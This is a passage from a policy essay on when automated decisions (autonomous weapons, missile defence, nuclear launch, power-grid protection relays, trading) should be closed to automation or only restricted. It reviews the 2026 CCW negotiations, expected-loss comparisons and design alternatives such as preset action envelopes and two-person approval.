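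Most of these advantages don't require autonomy. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone isn't in danger either and can also wait before firing, and a camera can record a strike whether a person or a machine ordered it. Autonomy helps when a decision comes too fast for any person, as in missile defence, or when a machine is better at recognising targets. Arkin's argument therefore supports autonomy in some weapons, but it doesn't show that armies should leave decisions to machines when people have time to make them.

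Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, agrees that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law, but worries that too few people are investing in the controls this would require. (Conroy wrote the 2023 chapter under her earlier name, Devitt.) She also argues that people in the loop carefully planned some of the most shocking harm to civilians involving AI in current wars, and that the machine did exactly what they asked. This is a serious problem for the view that human control is enough, because control gives people the chance to show restraint, but they may not take it.

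Other opponents accept that human control matters but think existing law already covers it. Russia took this view at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the CCW's five-yearly review, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said human control was important for obeying the law, but it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Conroy argues in more detail that the law already obliges commanders to know enough about a weapon to answer for using it. Countries that have joined the main 1977 treaty on the laws of war must also review new weapons before using them.

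If existing law already requires what the draft describes, writing it down should add little burden for law-abiding armies. The objection is stronger where a treaty would go further, as with the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. If each state chooses its own methods, it is also hard to tell when one has broken the rules. Austria warned at the same meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

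*Warfare* raises the worry that technology may change a lot in five years, so rules written now may not fit it. That is a good reason to avoid technical definitions, but limits on area, time and number of attacks should last longer because they apply to any weapon that looks for its own targets.

Jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its operator, which is a strong objection to requiring a person to approve every attack. An owner who expects jamming will be tempted to build in a mode that works without approval. Jamming is a much weaker objection to the measures in the December draft, because a time limit or a boundary stored on board the weapon still works when the link is cut.

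Rivals might also cheat. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could turn one into the other with a software update. Past treaties give mixed evidence on how much this matters. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which armies had not yet put into wide use. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and the ban has largely held. None of those three joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. Armies could manage without blinding lasers, but countries that expect to need autonomous weapons against a larger neighbour may see them more as they see landmines.

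Still, some limits make sense even if rivals ignore them. A commander who confines the radar munition to a checked area also protects friendly radars and saves munitions. An army that accepts a ban on targeting people takes a greater risk, because an enemy who ignored the ban could gain a real advantage.

### Control by standing instruction

If the link to a weapon may fail and the weapon may act too fast for people to stop it, they could try to control it beforehand. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on documents in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

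A team that includes the commander, lawyers and technical experts would first rehearse the mission in simulation. They would slow down fast events, such as an automatic reply to a cyberattack, enough for people to think through each decision. They would speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, to prevent boredom. The finished directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the safety procedures, the records the weapon must keep, and who is responsible for what. The directive for the radar munition might forbid attacks within 500 metres of a hospital and require the weapon to keep circling if it can't identify a signal.

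This answers the accountability argument better than most proposals do, because someone with time to think has signed a document that investigators can read afterwards. It also suits people, who are better at careful planning than at watching a quiet screen for hours.

Devitt herself raises the most damaging objection, which is that medical directives have existed since the 1970s and much evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illnesses take unexpected turns, and conversations held in advance rarely go deep enough to cover them. She replies that an autonomous system can be confined to a few functions, and that its instructions will not change the way a patient's wishes can. But that also removes a safeguard, because a doctor can see when a patient's instructions no longer fit the case, while a munition will go on following its own.

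The number of possible situations is also a problem. A mission that depends on only ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether civilians are nearby, has 1,024 possible combinations, and no team will rehearse them all. How the weapon behaves in unforeseen situations therefore matters a lot. The radar munition has a safe default, which is not to attack, but a ship's missile defence may not have one.

The Tornado case shows how advance instructions can fail. It began with a target definition that people had written too broadly long before the battle. Wiener asked for people to be certain of a machine's purpose, but that certainty is very hard to achieve.

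Delegations in Geneva are still debating whether control exercised in advance counts as control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked them whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the system selects a target. The December draft partly allows for this, since its limits on area and time are themselves instructions given in advance. But under the draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has set its target parameters, so a signed directive would not exempt it from the rules. A directive would also not satisfy the moral argument, because the commander who signs it doesn't know who will die. An anti-personnel mine is an extreme case, since somebody decided where to bury it, perhaps after long thought, and it may kill a child years later.

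### Where the negotiations stand

The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty. In 2023 its members asked the experts to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later.

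The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law, and restricts systems that cannot comply. The chair told the September meeting that the text also specifies how people exercise that control. The United States, Russia and China accepted it, so the remaining dispute is over what human control requires and whether the rules should be binding.

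The text had been stronger a few days earlier. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text during the last 15 hours of talks. Each country brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The rewrite removed requirements that weapons work in a "predictable and reliable" way, that people consider ethics, and that a person review targets selected by AI before an attack. The report relied partly on anonymous sources, but Austria also complained publicly that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

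The Post noted that the deleted clauses resembled parts of the Pentagon's own directive. The United States had apparently helped remove from an international text some of the safeguards it had adopted at home. That fits its stated preference for voluntary rules, which it can change on its own.

The agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system leaves room for argument. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could extend to sensors and software that merely might feed information to a weapon. This affects human control because people can't set limits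 on a system without knowing what belongs to it. In a large network, the parts that find and attack a target may change from one strike to the next.

The elements don't bind anyone yet. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the experts' final session that it could accept them on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations. The fuller December draft had also been cautious, saying that human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law, but only that states "should" ensure it through measures such as limits on time and area.

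Supporters of a treaty had hoped that the Review Conference in November would start formal negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries wanted a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 2028 instead. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold treats as a sign of broad support for international controls.

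The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented one. It instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "international instrument", and put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is done. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

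The Stop Killer Robots campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, may overstate how firm the majority is, since Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a treaty or open to negotiating one. Even a firm majority can't adopt a protocol under the consensus rule, so the United States and Russia can block binding rules in 2028 if they still oppose them. The other countries could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines, but it would probably not include the countries with the most advanced weapons.

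## Which decisions should be closed to automation, and which only restricted?

The Geneva talks are only about weapons, but the argument for keeping people in control also applies to other automated decisions. In its general form, it has four premises:

1. The action is irreversible.
2. The system can take it by mistake.
3. No person can correct the mistake in time.
4. Waiting for a person to decide is affordable.

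Therefore, nobody should automate the action.

Whether a decision should be closed to automation or only restricted depends largely on how much harm waiting would do. A ship's missile defence and an automated nuclear launch system can both kill by mistake before anyone has time to intervene. But the ship will be hit if its crew waits too long, whereas a country with missiles on submarines can wait and still retaliate.

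Some recent proposals leave this premise out. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) would give AI systems no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as the use of force, the shutdown of critical infrastructure and large financial liquidations. Read literally, that would bar AI from controlling the gun that is a ship's last defence. *LERA* (2026) proposes requiring human judgement before an automated system acts, and accepts the resulting delay for the sake of safety and accountability. The delay is usually acceptable for a bank, but not for a crew with six seconds to respond.

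The table compares five kinds of decision. A safe state is a condition in which a system can stop and stay without doing harm.

| Decision | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | Is there a safe state? | Who can stop everyone at once? | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading by one firm | Milliseconds per order, minutes to ruin | Mostly, with money | Yes, with the program off, though the firm still holds what it bought | The firm, for its own programs | The action is irreversible |
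| Trading across an exchange | Seconds to minutes | Partly, by cancelling trades | Yes, a short halt | The exchange | The action is irreversible |
| Missile defence | Seconds to about a minute | Not if it hits an aircraft with people on board | Not during an attack | Nobody | Waiting is affordable |
| Offensive strikes | Seconds to hours | No | Usually, by holding fire | Nobody, though each side can stop its own | Usually none |
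| Nuclear launch | Minutes to decide | No | Yes, if enough missiles would survive an attack | Nobody | None, if enough missiles would survive |

By this argument, nuclear launch should be closed to automation, at least in any country that could still retaliate after an attack. Automation in trading and missile defence should only be restricted.

Offensive strikes are harder to classify because they vary so much. If jamming cuts the link to a drone that is looking for radars, waiting may mean giving up the mission, which is a loss but seldom a disaster. The case for a ban is stronger for a machine that hunts for people, because it is more likely to make a mistake and its operators can usually hold fire safely. The exception is when enemy soldiers are about to overrun an outpost, because holding fire is then dangerous.

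### Comparing the two mistakes

The premises are either true or false, but whether waiting is affordable is a matter of degree. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They compare how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, what those mistakes cost and how likely a failure is to begin with. In a simplified form, automation is better when

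chance of a wrong automatic act × its cost < chance that human delay lets harm through × cost of that harm

Suppose a warship spends a month in a war zone, with a 20% chance that someone fires a missile at it. If an officer must approve each shot, the missile gets through half the time and kills an average of 40 sailors. In automatic mode, the ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting down an airliner with 200 people on board.

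automatic mode: 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 expected deaths

human approval: 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 expected deaths

Automatic mode is 20 times safer here. In peaceful waters, where the chance of a missile might be 1 in 100,000, requiring human approval would lead to only 0.0002 expected deaths, and automatic mode would be 1,000 times more dangerous. So it makes little sense to permit or ban automatic missile defence everywhere. Whether to allow it should depend on where the ship is, and somebody has to remember to switch it off in peaceful waters.

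The simplified comparison assumes that the crew never fires by mistake and the machine never misses a missile. The crew of the Vincennes did fire by mistake. A fuller version counts both kinds of mistake, once for the crew and once for the machine:

expected loss = (chance of an attack × chance of missing it × cost of a miss) + (chance of no attack × chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm)

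The harm from delaying a nuclear launch is less obvious, because retaliation doesn't stop warheads already on their way. Automation's main benefit would be deterring attacks that a slower or less certain response would not deter. Suppose an automated system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, and a nuclear war kills 100 million people.

| Country | Expected deaths a year from wrong launches | Chance a year of an attack that only automation would deter | Expected deaths a year from such attacks |
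|---|---|---|---|
| Has submarines that nobody can find | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Could lose all its missiles in one attack | 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20,000 |

The first country should clearly keep people in charge. The second has a case for automation, unless it can hide its missiles instead.

These figures assume that the death toll is known. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing risks from advanced AI, points out that for catastrophes such as military escalation, neither the average loss nor the likelihood of the worst outcomes is known. The worst outcomes can account for most of the average. Suppose a wrong launch has a 90% chance of killing 100 million people and a 10% chance of killing 5 billion, because smoke blocks the sun and crops fail. The most likely toll is still 100 million, but the average is 590 million. Expected deaths from wrong launches rise to 59,000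 a year, and the second country no longer has a case for automation.

However, an attack that automation would have deterred could also cause a famine. If a famine were just as likely in that case, both sides of the comparison would grow by the same factor and automation would look better again. It is probably less likely, because fewer weapons would explode if the victim couldn't retaliate.

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear" in 1979. As *Metis AI* (2026) summarises it, people should give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when the consequences are irreversible. This principle helps when someone wants to risk a catastrophe to save time or money, but it helps less with automated retaliation, because its supporters also fear a nuclear war.

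The chance of a wrong launch is even harder to estimate than the harm it would do. Sixty years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 5%, which is 500 times the figure in the example. Nobody can test a nuclear launch system against real nuclear attacks, whereas a trading firm can measure its program's error rate over millions of orders and a navy can test a gun against target drones.

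### Relays that protect the power grid

Fast automation is often the safeguard in power grids. A protection relay monitors the current and voltage on a power line. If it detects a short circuit, it trips, opening switches that disconnect the line before the equipment burns out. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report on the 2003 North American blackout, relays can do this in less than a tenth of a second. A person would be too slow to prevent the damage, and operators can usually reconnect a line that a relay has tripped by mistake.

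Relays misoperate fairly often. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, counts 1,085 misoperations in 2024 against 19,370 operations in its *State of Reliability* (2025), a rate of 5.6%. That rate would be unacceptable in a nuclear launch system. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common type of misoperation, and the grid can usually manage without one line for a while. A relay that fails to trip or trips too slowly is worse, and this happened six times in the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. NERC traced 43% of the 2024 misoperations to human performance, mostly settings that people had entered incorrectly in advance.

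Many small automatic disconnections can still add up to a disaster. On 14 August 2003, power lines in northeast Ohio began to fail at 3:05 p.m. An hour later, a relay disconnected a major line that had no short circuit. Its backup function was meant to detect distant faults, but heavy load and low voltage produced the same readings as a distant fault. The power shifted to other lines and overloaded them, and their relays disconnected them too. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down and tens of millions of people had lost power. The task force concluded that people cannot stop such a cascade once it starts, and that the backup function had shortened the time in which operators might have contained it.

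Other automatic systems limited the damage. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers so that the rest keep their power, helped save most of New England from the blackout. The task force's modelling suggested that a similar system in northeast Ohio, triggered by low voltage, might have reduced or prevented the overloads that spread the failure.

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because the voltage rose too high. Operators in Spain could lower it by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, but only by hand. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32 and that there was no time to connect the rest. The first of three large groups of generators tripped at 12:32:57. Twenty-four seconds later, Spain's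 main lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

Automation did harm here too. Generators disconnected automatically when the voltage rose, many of them at settings that didn't match the rules or the grid's needs, and this pushed the voltage up further. Automatic load shedding also switched on but couldn't stop the blackout, because it protects against a shortage of power and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage.

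### Perrow and his critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow counted power grids among the systems he called tightly coupled. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains that a tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps follow a fixed order, and nobody can delay them. Perrow developed his theory after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and published it in *Normal Accidents* in 1984.

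Some of these systems are also complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. Operators could handle each small failure by itself, but several can combine into something they don't understand, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they work it out. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because, though rare, they are built into the system. His chart puts nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons and military early warning in this group. The group excludes dams, which are tightly coupled but simple, and universities, which are complex but loosely coupled because a dean can withdraw a bad decision.

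The theory also suggests why it is hard to put the right person in charge. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, but complexity requires decisions by those closest to the trouble, who are more likely to understand it. In June 1980, for example, the false alarm seems to have reached the White House faster than the command posts' doubts about it.

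Perrow concluded that people should abandon some systems that could cause a catastrophe, scale others back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree that complexity and coupling add to risk, but object that Perrow classified whole industries. His chart lists mining as loosely coupled, although it is very dangerous, and airliners as tightly coupled, although they are very safe. By then, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly by their accident rates, which would make the theory circular.

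The lack of accidental nuclear explosions is weaker evidence against Perrow than it looks, because a system can come close to catastrophe many times without having one. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other conditions for a disaster, such as an unfavorable wind or a large population nearby, were missing.

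Leveson and colleagues are right that design matters. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake before it causes a crash. People can often choose how much time they will have to respond, even though they can't slow down electricity or an enemy's missile. So if waiting for a person would do too much harm now, a change in design may reduce that harm enough to make waiting acceptable.

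### Between a ban and permission

Lengthening the time available is the most thorough alternative to a ban, because it can give people enough time to exercise real control. For example, a country can put missiles on submarines, and rival navies can keep their drones further apart. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that designers may have to reduce the speed or scope of an AI system's decisions to match what its supervisors can follow. This usually makes the system more expensive or reduces its performance. *Accidents, Normal* reports that Canada's nuclear reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. Owners may also use the extra time for something else, as when an airport with better radar fits in more flights. Extra time is also useless if nobody acts, as in Ohio, where nobody contained the problem during the first hour.

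When people can't be given more time to decide, they can set in advance what the machine may do. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, calls this an "action envelope". An accountable person approves a class of actions, and the machine may take any of them immediately, as long as the organisation can reverse them soon enough. For example, a program might block a suspicious internet address, with the block expiring after an hour. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a similar approach for banks, with controls that depend on the size of the action. A system could take small, reversible actions by itself, while people would review medium ones afterwards and approve large ones beforehand. Some actions would stay off limits, but the model leaves the thresholds to future work.

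Preset limits delay or block useful actions that fall outside them. They fail when someone sets them too wide, as with Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile, or when they apply to each action separately while the harm adds up, as with Knight Capital's millions of small trades.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of five criteria. The others are the severity of the harm, the time available, exposure to attackers and whether an independent check exists. His framework covers software, and he says that physical systems need separate treatment because they often can't reverse their actions. But the idea of an independent check is useful for missile defence. A rule limiting automatic fire to targets flying a few metres above the sea at twice the speed of sound would protect airliners, which never fly that way, even if the rest of the software misidentified them. The rule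 would be much less useful for Patriot, which also has to deal with aircraft-like targets at ordinary heights.

Another option is to let automation stop an action but not start one, as exchanges do with circuit breakers. A government could have a program block a nuclear launch order if the satellites and radars disagreed. Such systems sometimes stop things unnecessarily, and they can't shoot down a missile. Stopping can also be harmful, as it was when generators disconnected in Spain. An enemy who learned how to trigger the launch block could prevent a country from retaliating.

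Two-person approval is inexpensive and familiar. American missile crews need two officers to launch, although the president alone can give the order. If each of two people wrongly approves a request once in 100 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so once in 10,000. If the second person repeats the first one's mistake half the time, perhaps because they are looking at the same screen, both will do so once in 200. Requiring two approvals also takes longer and blocks more valid requests. If each person independently refuses one valid request in 20, together they will block almost one in ten. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which should make their mistakes more independent.

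Replacing the second person with a second machine has the same weakness. Ghanem describes a 2026 experiment in which AI agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed on the same problems. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. This was a large improvement, but failures would have fallen much further if the versions had made independent mistakes.

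### Rivals, hidden software and human error

Supporters of automation argue that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a scenario in which military leaders would all prefer less automation but automate anyway because they don't trust their rivals to hold back. This is a serious objection to limiting automation in offensive strikes, where the side that finds and hits targets faster may win, but a weaker one for nuclear launch. An automated launch system might make a country's threats more believable, but it wouldn't make its missiles fly any faster, so other countries would have little reason to copy it.

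Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. They also note that autonomous vessels might one day follow or attack submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A country that builds such vessels could therefore push its rival towards automated launch. Leaving the rival's submarines alone would reduce that danger, but the country would give up an advantage in war.

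Countries also cannot easily check whether a rival is keeping its promises, since a software update could remove a weapon's need for human approval overnight. Inspectors can more easily check physical facts, such as how many weapons a country has, how far they can fly and whether a cable connects its warning computers to its launch system. Secure records could show after an attack whether a person had approved it, if the attacker handed them over. Regulators have an easier job with trading firms because they can demand the records and fine a firm that refuses.

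The less countries can verify compliance with an agreement, the more it depends on each of them wanting to comply anyway. A ban on automated nuclear launch is well suited to these conditions because a country with well-hidden submarines loses little by keeping people in charge, even if its rivals cheat. An army that gives up autonomous attacks could lose much more.

When a decision can wait, human error is a good reason to add a machine's check, but not to remove the person. Critics also point out that people make mistakes, and machines are already better at some tasks. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition in which automated systems, with no human help, found 54 of 63 security flaws that the organisers had planted in software. But a system's owner can require a person and a machine to agree before it acts. Suppose a person would wrongly approve a launch in 1 of 100 false alarms and a machine in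 1 of 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve in only 1 of 100,000. Requiring both approvals would also make the country fail to respond quickly to more real attacks, which is tolerable if it can respond later.

A person who must approve a machine's decisions may only rubber-stamp them, especially if there are many. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often it is wrong. If it is wrong 2% of the time and someone has approved 1,000 decisions in a row, about 20 of them were probably mistakes. Ghanem predicts that checking a sample of decisions afterwards would catch more errors than having someone approve every one, but this is still a hypothesis.

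When there is too little time for a competent review, Ghanem thinks the choice is between automation within preset limits and no automation. Automation within limits is better for a ship under missile attack, since an officer's approval would add little except delay. It is better not to automate a nuclear launch, because a president with ten minutes and one screen might still rubber-stamp an attack after a false alarm, but could also decide to wait.
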